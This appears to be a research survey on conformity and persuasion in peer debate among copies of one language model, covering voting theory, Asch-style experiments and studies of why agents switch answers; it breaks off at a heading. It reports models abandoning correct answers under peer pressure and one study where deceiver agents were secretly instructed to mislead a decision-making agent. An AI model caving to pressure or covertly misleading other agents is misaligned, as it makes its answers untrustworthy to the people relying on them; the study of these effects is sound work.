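# Conformity and convergence in debate among copies of one language model

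## How copies of one model debate a question

In peer debate, several instances of a language model answer the same question alone, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues introduced the version that later studies have built on. They proposed it as a way to get more accurate answers from a model without retraining it. The instances usually end up agreeing, often on the answer that most of them gave at the start, and sometimes on a wrong answer.

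As of 2026, AI companies run hundreds or thousands of instances of one model on a single problem, and someone has to decide how much to trust their agreement. A common technique is to draw several answers and keep the most frequent one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counts it among the most widely used in practice. The technique assumes that agreement is evidence of correctness. If the instances agree because they share a blind spot, or because they conformed to one another, a thousand matching answers may be little better evidence than one.

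### Why copies give different answers

A copy, or agent, is one running instance of a model. All copies have the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to text. But each copy has its own context, which consists of its instructions, the question and everything else it has read or written so far. A team of agents is called a same-model team if they all run one model and a mixed team if they run different models.

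Copies of one model have identical weights, so they give different answers to the same question only because of chance. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probabilities depend on a setting called temperature: a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 one token has a probability of 70% and the only alternative has 30%. The more likely token's probability rises to about 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 60% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 100%.

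One early difference in sampling can lead two copies to reason differently, because every later token depends on the ones before it. In an example from Du and colleagues, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy subtracted 35 from 175, doubled the result for the emeralds and reached the correct total of 595. Another called the number of rubies x, never solved for x, tried a few values and settled on 225. The operator can also add variety by giving each copy a different prompt. When Du and colleagues told the copies to behave like a professor, a doctor or a mathematician, accuracy after debate rose from 71.1% to 74.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

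### From separate answers to a final vote

The standard procedure has four steps.

1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing any other agent's. The most common answer at this stage is the initial vote.
2. The software copies the other agents' responses into each agent's context, or a summary of them if the group is large.
3. A prompt asks each agent for an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
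4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the answer of the group.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formally describe the debate, including the final vote. In their version, each agent's new response is sampled from a distribution that depends on the debate prompt, the question, its own previous response and its peers' previous responses. All agents revise at once, so none receives a peer's new answer until the next round.

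For example, three agents are asked for the final price of an 80-euro coat after a shop cuts the price by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. Agents A and B reason that the two changes cancel and answer 80 euros. Agent C works out that the price fell to 60 and then rose by 15, and correctly answers 75. The initial majority vote is 80. In the next round, A and B each read one peer who agrees with them and one who disagrees, while C reads two peers who disagree. C may switch to 80, which produces wrong unanimity, with every agent giving the same incorrect answer. Or A and B may check C's arithmetic and correct themselves. C may also adopt 80 in the same round that A adopts 75, which leaves the team still split 2 to 1 for 80, but with A now holding the correct answer instead of C.

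A plain vote on the first answers would have returned 80, which is wrong, so in this case discussion could only help. If two copies had started with 75 and one with 80, the vote would have been right, and discussion could only have preserved or spoiled the result. Whether debate improves accuracy depends on how often agents switch in each direction, and on why they switch. It is conformity if C switches because two peers hold the other answer, and persuasion if A switches because of the arithmetic C wrote down. The transcript may not show which occurred, since an agent that conforms can still write a plausible reason for its new answer.

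In their main experiments, Du and colleagues had three agents debate for two rounds, all running on GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT then used. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0%, and the debating team 81.8%. Later studies have disputed debate's advantage over majority voting. In some debates, every agent started out wrong and the team still reached the right answer. In others, the agents converged on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it.

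Du and colleagues also remarked that the agents were relatively "agreeable", and suggested that training on instructions and human feedback might be the reason. They compared two prompts. The shorter one asked each agent for an updated response based on the other agents' opinions. The longer one told each agent to use those opinions as additional advice, which made the agents more "stubborn" about their own solutions. Stubborn agents took longer to agree but reached better final answers. These observations concern one model from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they were an early sign that faster agreement doesn't necessarily produce better answers.

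### What a vote can correct

The argument for asking several voters instead of one goes back to a theorem about choosing between two options, one of them correct, that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, which assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

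If three voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 counts the voters who could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such voters, it is right 83.7% of the time. When each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, if three voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

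Copies of one model can make the same mistakes even before they read each other's answers, because their answers have nearly every cause in common, including the weights, the training data behind them and the wording of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a tempting mistake to infer that votes are independent because they do not affect one another. Such votes can still go wrong together if they have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same way of looking at it. Random sampling varies the reasoning each copy produces, but any misconception in the weights is present in every copy.

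Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time overall. On three quarters of questions, each copy has a 90% chance of being right. On the remaining quarter, something in the question misleads the model, and the chance is 10%. A majority vote of three copies then scores 73.6%, instead of the 78.4% it would score if each copy had a 70% chance on every question. On the misleading questions, voting reduces accuracy from 10% to 2.8%. Adding copies brings the overall score closer to 75%, but never past it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved the corresponding result for juries, whose members share evidence but, unlike copies of a model, have different minds. However many jurors there are, the probability of a correct verdict can at best approach the probability that their shared evidence is not misleading.

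Althoubi measured the overlap directly by drawing eight answers per question from each of several open models and computing how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, two errors picked at random from the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Errors from the Qwen3 models matched 61% to 65% of the time with the models' reasoning mode off, and 74% to 77% with it on. Errors matched less often when the models had to produce a number instead of choosing an option. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, they matched 10% to 14% of the time with reasoning off and 19% to 26% with it on. The reasoning mode also made the models wrong less often, which roughly offset the effect of the additional shared errors on the overall accuracy of the vote.

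Copies of one model sometimes make the same mistake, and a majority vote then keeps it. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a single call to a Gemini model scored 78.54 on questions about video clips, while a majority vote over three runs of the same model scored 77.38. The gap is small, but the errors were systematic. The same misreading, such as counting one person twice across two shots, appeared in two or three of the runs and so won the vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses such losses as an effective number of independent voters. If the average correlation between errors is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. In the same paper, an attempt to lower the correlation by telling voters to use different strategies on competition mathematics failed. Different models can also share mistakes. In *Correlated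 Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

Peer debate adds a second kind of dependence. After the exchange, the agents' votes influence each other, so the independent random variation between them starts to disappear as well. In return, the agents see each other's reasons, which a vote doesn't convey. In Du and colleagues' experiments, some teams whose members all began with wrong answers reached the right one through debate, which voting alone could not have achieved. Peer debate assumes that sharing reasons helps more than losing independence hurts.

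### Debate in front of a judge

An older proposal, also called debate, has a different purpose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to check unaided. Two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

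"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point where the exchange ends, and doesn't need to know about every destination. An agent that abandons its answer halfway and proposes Hawaii loses. In peer debate, switching to Hawaii would count as a revision, which the procedure is meant to produce. Peer debate has no judge, its agents have no opposing interests, and its success depends on the answer they settle on.

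Evidence about one procedure therefore does not carry over to the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges who followed a debate between opposed AI systems improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while weaker AI models acting as judges showed no such gain. This result is about judges, so it leaves open what happens when the debaters are free to change sides.

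### Conformity, in public and in private

Researchers describe agents that change sides when facing a majority in terms borrowed from social psychology, especially from the experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who compared the lengths of lines and announced their judgments aloud. All but one student in each group were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do the task alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 real subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their judgments. About a quarter of them never did so. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when correct answers earned money.

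Asch then varied the group. One opponent had almost no effect (3.6% errors), two had some (13.6%), and three had nearly the full effect (31.8%). A majority of fifteen had no more effect than three. A single ally who answered correctly cut errors by three quarters. Even an ally who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors to 9%, so the majority's unanimity mattered more than its size.

In interviews afterwards, some of the subjects who had yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Others had gone along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called the first kind of influence informational, which means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and the second normative, which means meeting their expectations. In a version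 of Asch's task where subjects sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, the average number of errors fell from 7.08 to 5.92, so the pressure of being watched explained only part of the conformity. Errors fell much further, to about 1.4, when these screened-off subjects first wrote their own judgment on a sheet of paper. Agents in peer debate also write down an answer before they see anyone else's, though it would take experiments to show whether that protects them in the same way.

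The two influences tend to have different effects. *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from a BCcampus psychology textbook, defines public compliance as a change in what a person says but not in what they believe, and private acceptance as a real change of opinion. Researchers can tell them apart by asking the person again when the group is gone. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif did this in the 1930s with people who had judged in a group how far a point of light seemed to move in a dark room. They kept to the group's estimate when they were alone again, so they had privately accepted it.

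An experimenter can also ask a language model for its answer in private. In this report, "withholding" means stating the majority's answer in the debate while giving a different one in private. Testing for it takes more care with a model than with people, because Sherif's subjects kept the group's estimate after they left the group. Once the debate is removed from a copy's context, the copy retains nothing of it, and its answer is just another first-round sample from the same weights. To learn what the debate changed, the experimenter has to keep the peers' answers in the context and change only who the prompt says will see the reply.

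## Why an agent changes its answer

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses may not have been influenced by them. Language models often change an answer when simply asked the question again, which this report calls reconsideration instability. An agent may also change its answer because it sees which answers its peers gave, or because it reads their reasons. In an ordinary debate, a single prompt combines all three influences.

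An experimenter can separate the possible reasons for a change of answer by restarting a copy repeatedly from the same point with different information in its context, which is impossible with a human juror. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* to trace each change to the least information sufficient to produce it.

### Three versions of the second round

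Five agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They disagreed on 1,040 of the questions, and only those went to a second round. With five agents per question, that makes 5,200 cases. In every case the agent answered again under three separate conditions:

1. In the self-reflection control, the agent saw the question, its own previous answer and a request to reconsider.
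2. In the answers-only condition, it also saw the answers of its four peers.
3. In the full-reasoning condition, it also read the reasoning behind those answers.

None of the prompts mentioned a majority or indicated whether the peers were reliable.

If an agent changed its answer in the self-reflection control, Hao and colleagues attributed the change to instability, whatever the agent did in the other two conditions. If it kept its answer there but switched to a peer's answer in the answers-only condition, they counted the case as strict conformity. If it kept its answer in both and switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning, they called the change reasoning-induced. In 1,687 cases the agent never changed its answer, and in another 143 it switched to an answer no peer had given.

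| What was enough to change the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 452 | 727 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 | 960 |
| Reading peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 | 487 |

The agent changed its answer with no peers present in 1,923 cases, or 37% of the total. Of the remaining 3,277 cases, in which the agent had kept its answer when alone, 960 (29.3%) showed strict conformity. An earlier version of the paper grouped moves between two wrong answers with new errors, and so described 63.6% of conformity as harmful. When the two are counted separately, 31% of the conforming moves created an error and 36% corrected one.

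### Being asked again

Much of the instability may be the same random variation that made the agents disagree in the first place. The experiment used a temperature of 0, which in theory removes chance, but commercial models still vary at that setting, as the AI company Thinking Machines describes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Small variations are most likely to alter the final answer when the model is close to undecided, and the 1,040 questions are probably rich in such cases. If five agents split 4 to 1, two of them picked at random differ 40% of the time, and under any other split they differ more often. An agent that was asked again changed its answer 37% of the time, so it was about as likely to disagree with its earlier self as with another copy. (The comparison is rough, because selecting questions for disagreement inflates the 40%.)

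The prompt may also have contributed. It showed the agent its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the agent had to work through the problem again. On GPQA-Diamond, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased instability from 39% to 47%, while the strict conformity rate fell from 29% to 27%. This would be expected if instability is largely due to chance and conformity is not.

When asked again without any debate, agents changed 45% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones, which raised accuracy on the contested questions from 36.9% to 42.2%. The same tendency to switch can help or harm, depending on how accurate the agents are to begin with, so this gain need not contradict *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), which reported that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. That paper prompted Hao and colleagues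 to include a control without peers.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to describe how accuracy changes when a language model is asked the same question repeatedly. Let p be the probability that a right answer becomes wrong in the next round, and q the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If accuracy is now a, after the next round it is a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q. Accuracy stops changing when the losses, ap, equal the gains, (1 − a)q, which happens at a = q/(p + q).

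In the GPT-4o experiment, p was 452/1,918, or about 0.24, and q was 727/3,282, or about 0.22. If those rates held over many rounds, accuracy would settle at about 48%. The agents started below that level, so asking again raised their accuracy. At the same rates, a group that started at 70% would fall to about 60% after one round. He and colleagues observed both gains and losses. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% on mathematics problems when they repeatedly told it to think again. GPT-4.1-nano, which scored only about 10% on the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, gained about two points, possibly because switching at random from a wrong answer sometimes produces the right one.

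The wording of the request also affects how often an answer changes. When He and colleagues repeated the question to Gemini without telling it to think again, its accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. Hao and colleagues tested two ways of asking again, and 8.8% of answers changed under one and 16.7% under the other. A request to reconsider can act as a hint that the first answer was wrong, and newer models differ widely in how much their answers change in response. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 went from 133 correct answers to 67, with 72 new errors and 6 corrections. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 169 to 174, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 131 to 132. When the follow-up was "You are wrong!", Claude fell to 49 and GPT-5.2 only to 114.

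Models also differed widely in the debate experiment's self-reflection control, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers on MMLU-Pro and Qwen-Plus changed 74.1%. Each rate covers only the contested questions, on which that model's own copies disagreed. Of the 4,900 questions, 141 were contested for DeepSeek and 337 for Qwen. The rate can also vary for a single model, as DeepSeek's rose to 40.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Measuring how many of a team's answer changes are due to peers therefore requires running the control with the same model, questions and prompt.

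Agents can change their minds during a discussion even when they have nobody to conform to. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five GPT-3.5 agents play people of different nationalities and debate questions about international relations. In groups where all five had privately given the same opinion before the debate, 14.5% of the agents privately gave a different one afterwards.

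### Seeing what the peers answered

In the answers-only condition, the GPT-4o agents changed their answers in 2,436 cases, or 47%. In 55% of those cases, the agent had also changed its answer in the self-reflection control, with no peers present, so a change alone isn't evidence that peers caused it. A study without that control might have reported 47% as the rate of conformity.

Subtracting one rate from the other understates strict conformity. The difference between 47% and 37% is 10 points, but strict conformity occurred in 18% of all cases. The difference is smaller mainly because seeing peers' answers was sometimes accompanied by more stability. In about 580 cases, an agent changed its answer when alone but kept it when it saw the others'. With Qwen-Plus the difference is negative, since the model changed 74% of its answers alone and only 48% with its peers' answers in view. Hao and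 colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have stabilized an otherwise very unstable model.

The strict measure can also be wrong, because it treats one run of the control as proof of what an agent would do alone. An agent that changes its answer at random may keep it in the control but switch to a peer's answer in the answers-only condition, which counts as conformity. An agent that happened to change its answer in the control can't count as conforming, even if its peers would have changed its answer. The 29.3% is a better estimate of conformity than the raw rate of change, but it could be too high or too low.

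Agents that had been stable alone adopted a peer's right answer nearly twice as often as a peer's wrong one when at least one peer had such an answer. In the 1,466 cases where a stable agent was right, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 20% of the time. In the 1,811 cases where a stable agent was wrong, it adopted a peer's right answer 19% of the time, but in 49% of those cases no peer was right. Where at least one peer was right, the rate was about 38%. The 20% rate needs no such adjustment, because on a contested question an agent with the right answer always has at least one peer with a wrong one.

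These rates still mix cases in which one peer held the right answer with cases in which several did, so Hao and colleagues constructed the peers' answers and varied how many of the four were correct. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer made little difference, and most of the gain came with the second. Exchanging answers therefore works best when the right answer already has support. But if three of five agents have the right answer from the start, a majority vote would also find it.

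The balance of peers matters much less when an agent starts with the right answer to a question the model finds easy. Hao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus on 14,055 cases that both had answered correctly, most of them on questions where the GPT-4o copies had all agreed. Each model saw three anonymous peers give the same wrong answer and one give the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%. On contested questions, GPT-4o had given up 20% of its stable, correct answers, even though the opposition was often weaker than three to one. Measuring conformity only where copies disagree will therefore overstate how easily a majority can move a model in general.

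Newer models may also change their answers less often. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had pairs of GPT-5.6 Terra copies debate survey questions about political and social issues. The copies switched options in 4.1% of the turns sampled. But they had little to argue about. When given no instruction about tone, they reported strong agreement with 87% of the messages they answered. The questions also have no correct answer, so the result can't show whether the model would keep a right answer or give up a wrong one.

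### Reading the peers' reasons

In 487 cases, agents kept their answer when they saw only the answers of four peers but changed it when they saw the peers' reasoning. Of these changes, 146 were corrections and 166 were new errors, making this the only row of the table in which errors outnumber corrections. The sorting method makes reasoning look worse than it was, because any agent that bare answers could move was counted under conformity, even if a good argument would have persuaded it as well. Across all 5,200 cases, accuracy was 45.9% with full reasoning, 3.7 points higher than in the self-reflection control.

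An agent that changes its answer after reading an argument also hasn't necessarily been persuaded by it. Extra text may change an answer regardless of what it says. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) included a control in which agents read reasoning copied from unrelated problems. Hao and colleagues tested the effect of bad reasoning more directly. In 500 cases, the prompt presented the right answer as the agent's own previous answer, and one peer then supported a wrong answer. The peer gave the answer alone, generic text that called the answer reasonable and suitable without addressing the question, or a specific but mistaken argument. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

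| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer only | 32.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| The answer with generic text | 20.8 | 85.8 | 60.0 |
| The answer with a specific wrong argument | 10.8 | 59.6 | 40.8 |

The specific argument lowered accuracy the most for all three models. The generic text lowered accuracy for GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus but raised it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the effect of empty reasoning depends on the model. The set-up also partly explains the low accuracy. In 247 of the 500 cases, the agent's real first answer was wrong. In 193 of those, the peer supported that same wrong answer, so some agents may have returned to their own mistake.

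A wrong argument can make a model abandon a correct answer even when no majority supports the argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until seven models had answered correctly, then showed them a coherent argument for a wrong option without saying that anyone disagreed. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers.

### The effect on the group's answer

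In the main experiment, debate produced about 190 more correct individual answers than self-reflection (a second round without peers), but the group's vote was no more accurate. Over all 4,900 questions, the initial vote was right 76.2% of the time, and the vote after either kind of second round was right 77.35% of the time. Debate, in which agents saw their peers' full reasoning, used 57% more tokens. An extra correct answer helps the group only if it changes which answer wins the vote, and agents tended to move towards answers that already had support. Comparing debate with the initial vote alone would have made the improvement look like an effect of the peers, when it came from asking the agents a second time.

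That comparison covers one round of exchange with one older model on multiple-choice questions. It doesn't rule out that peers add something over more rounds or on other tasks.

Hao and colleagues also tried to keep the helpful switches and prevent the harmful ones. They used the first-round answers to estimate how likely each agent was to follow its peers, relying mainly on how many peers shared its answer and how many agreed on a different one. They told the agents most likely to follow to switch only if they could name a concrete flaw in their first answer, and not merely because others had chosen differently.

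In the first version of this test, the researchers used the answer key to select only agents that were right and whose answers had been stable when they worked alone. Among the 294 at highest risk, the instruction reduced the share that switched to a peer's wrong answer from 53% to 39%. But any change by these agents is a mistake, so anything that makes them less likely to change their answers will count as an improvement.

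Without the answer key, the instruction still made agents less likely to follow their peers, by 9 percentage points among the 20% of agents at highest risk, but accuracy did not improve. Fewer than one in five of these high-risk agents had started with the right answer, so the instruction blocked corrections as well as new errors. Harmful switches were also harder to predict than switches in general. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, first-round features scored 0.80 at predicting whether an agent would adopt any peer's answer and 0.66 at predicting whether it would give up a right answer for a wrong one.

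## Which peers an agent follows, and whether it is persuaded

An agent that adopts a peer's answer usually writes an explanation for it. It may have reached the answer through that explanation or settled on the answer first. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small open models (8 to 10 billion parameters). Teams of three copies of the same model debated questions about facts, moral choices and whether to comply with a request. In cases where an agent had changed its answer, the researchers returned it to the point just after it had read its peers' messages and made it answer before writing any reasoning.

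Among the agents that changed their answer in debate, 65.4% with Qwen3.5-9B already gave the new answer before writing their reasons, as did 52.4% with Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% with Gemma-4-E4B. In the self-reflection control, the shares were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%, respectively. In about half or more of the changes in debate, then, the agent's written reasons came too late to produce its new answer.

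The peers' arguments may still have persuaded these agents, since a model can respond to an argument without writing anything down. The comparison with self-reflection also favours early answers in debate, because a debating agent has already seen the new answer from a peer. One control was harder to interpret. When Batra and colleagues inserted reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer, the gap for Qwen shrank from 43 points to 5, mainly because the rate under self-reflection rose to 48%. Neutral filler of the same length left the gap intact.

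Batra and colleagues tested whether peers' final answers or their reasoning influence an agent more. They measured the change in log p(Y) − log p(X), where X is the agent's previous answer, Y is the answer of a peer that disagrees, and p is the probability the model gives to each. On Qwen, seeing only the peers' final answers raised this quantity by an average of 0.59, which multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 1.8. Seeing only their reasoning, without the line that stated the final answer, raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. Reasoning made up 69% of the two effects combined on Qwen and 60% on Gemma.

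This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, who credited reasoning only when seeing peers' answers alone had not changed an agent's answer. The 69% probably also includes some influence from the answer itself, since an argument usually makes its conclusion obvious even without the final line.

### Influence without a speaker

A wrong answer can sway a model even when it isn't attributed to anyone. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six small open models answer multiple-choice questions. They then asked again after inserting a sentence such as "The answer is B" six times, naming the wrong option the model had rated most likely. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check.

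Hu and Qu then attributed the same answer to different speakers. When each line began with a label such as "Person 1" or "Person 2", the models abandoned fewer correct answers (57.4%) than when the lines had no speaker. Attributing the answer to a panel of expert professors raised the rate to 79.4%. When the asserted option did not exist, the models changed only 15.2% of their answers. Repeating one line could be more persuasive than having several named speakers each say it once. When copies of one model agree, they fill each other's contexts with this kind of repetition.

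These results suggest that some of what researchers count as conformity is a response to repeated text. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) also supports this. It gave three models a wrong message on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The models adopted the error about equally often whether the prompt attributed it to a teammate, a tool or nobody, although one model changed its answer too rarely for a firm comparison.

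The 66.5% figure is not a good estimate for debates among larger models. Hu and Qu's models had at most 9 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely gave up a correct answer to an easy question, even when most of its peers disagreed.

### Status, track record and group

Hu and Qu's expert panel shows that the way a speaker is described can add to the influence of its answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small open models the answers of six invented peers. When three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. Calling one of the peers a "team leader", "research director" or similar raised this to 20.6%. When all six peers agreed on one wrong answer, the figure was 62.9%, so unanimity had a much larger effect than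 rank.

Qu and colleagues concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with the split group, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of new errors by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of corrections by only 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the split group already contained three right answers, so unanimity had less room to raise corrections. The questions a model gets wrong are also likely to be harder. Results varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed unanimous peers, giving up 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

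A peer's stated record of accuracy had more influence than its title. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and gave it a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. In a separate test, they presented a peer's text as the agent's own previous response. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied the odds that the agent gave the answer in the message.

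| Change in the stated source | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor instead of a member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A strong track record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| A professor with a poor record instead of no description | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The agent itself instead of a peer | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

An agent has good reason to trust a peer's good record more than its title if the record is reported accurately. But copies of one model with the same instructions and tools are equally accurate in the long run. If one copy has been right more often on a few recent questions, the difference is mostly luck, and a prompt that reports it gives that copy undeserved influence.

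Agents may also respond to whether a peer belongs to their own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models faced seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no label, 16.4% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own family, and 6.9% when they were labeled as GPT models. Only the drop with the GPT label was statistically significant. Meaningless labels also had an effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a Blue majority in 16.4% of trials and a Green majority in 4.2%.

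A correct ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, but an ally from the majority's group had no effect on Soffer and colleagues' models. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. These models answered without reasoning, however. When they reasoned first, conformity to unlabelled peers fell by half, to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups disappeared. Agents in peer debate normally reason, so group labels probably matter less there.

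Arguments written by a related model may be more persuasive even without a label. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that made the final decision after reading responses from five peers, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. More capable deceivers generally misled the agent more, but on several tasks Qwen2.5-14B misled a Qwen agent more than GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that similar style or training made the arguments more convincing. If so, copies of one model would be especially good at persuading each other.

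### Removing the names

Every ordinary debate prompt contains at least one label, which separates the agent's own previous response from those of its peers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied the effect of this label in teams of five copies where each agent saw one peer. They considered only cases in which the agent and its peer had disagreed in the previous round. *Conformity*, in their narrower sense, is the share of these cases in which the agent switched to the peer's previous answer, for whatever reason. *Obstinacy* is the share in which it repeated its own. The two can sum to less than 1 because the agent can also choose a third answer.

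A model of belief explains why the gap between the two measures is informative. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight α and chooses answers with probabilities proportional to these weights. After reading the responses, it adds an amount w(self) to the weight of its own previous answer and w(peer) to that of its peer's. With S as the sum of all the weights after this update:

conformity − obstinacy = [α(peer's answer) − α(own answer) + w(peer) − w(self)] / S

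Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If it adds 1 to each weight, it repeats its own answer with probability 4/7, or 57%. If it still adds 1 to its own answer but adds 3 to the other because it came from a peer, it switches with probability 5/9, or 56%, although it found its own answer more plausible.

Among copies of one model, the difference between the two α terms should average zero, because both answers come from the same distribution and an agent is as likely to hold the more plausible one as its peer is. Any remaining average gap must come from the labels that identify who wrote each answer. Choi and colleagues tested this by removing the labels. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B had a conformity of 0.800 and an obstinacy of 0.192 with labels, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, conformity was 0.512 and obstinacy was 0.488, a gap of 0.024.

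Labels shifted the balance towards the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which on school mathematics repeated its own answer more than twice as often as it adopted its peer's. Removing the labels didn't always produce the balance of zero that the theory predicts. For Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, the balance went from 0.151 to −0.157.

Anonymity reduced harmful answer changes more than helpful ones, at least in the clearest case. With Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but adopted a peer's right answer only 14.9% less often.

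Batra and colleagues seem to have found the opposite bias, since attributing a text to the agent itself made the text more influential. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation, but the difference in methods may be. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two texts and measured the model's preference before it wrote anything, whereas Choi and colleagues removed the labels and counted the answers agents gave after a full response. Labels evidently change how much weight an agent gives the same text, but finding out in which direction may require a test with the actual prompt.

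### Confident peers

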